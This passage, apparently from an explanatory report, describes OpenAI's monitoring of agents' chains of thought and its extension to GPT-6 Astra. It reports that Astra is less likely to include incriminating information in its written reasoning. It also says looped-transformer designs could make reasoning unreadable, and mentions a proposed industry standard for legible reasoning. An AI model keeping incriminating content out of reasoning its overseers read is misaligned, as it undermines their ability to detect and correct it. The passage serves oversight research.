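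OpenAI relies more on reading what its agents write. Its software checks the full record of an agent's work, including its chain of thought. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended these checks to all customers' uses of the model that involve tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so developers also need ways to audit a model that do not depend on that reasoning.

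Changes in model design could make written reasoning even less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a type of network that passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its computation before it writes anything. The safety researchers who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that Astra itself had become harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.
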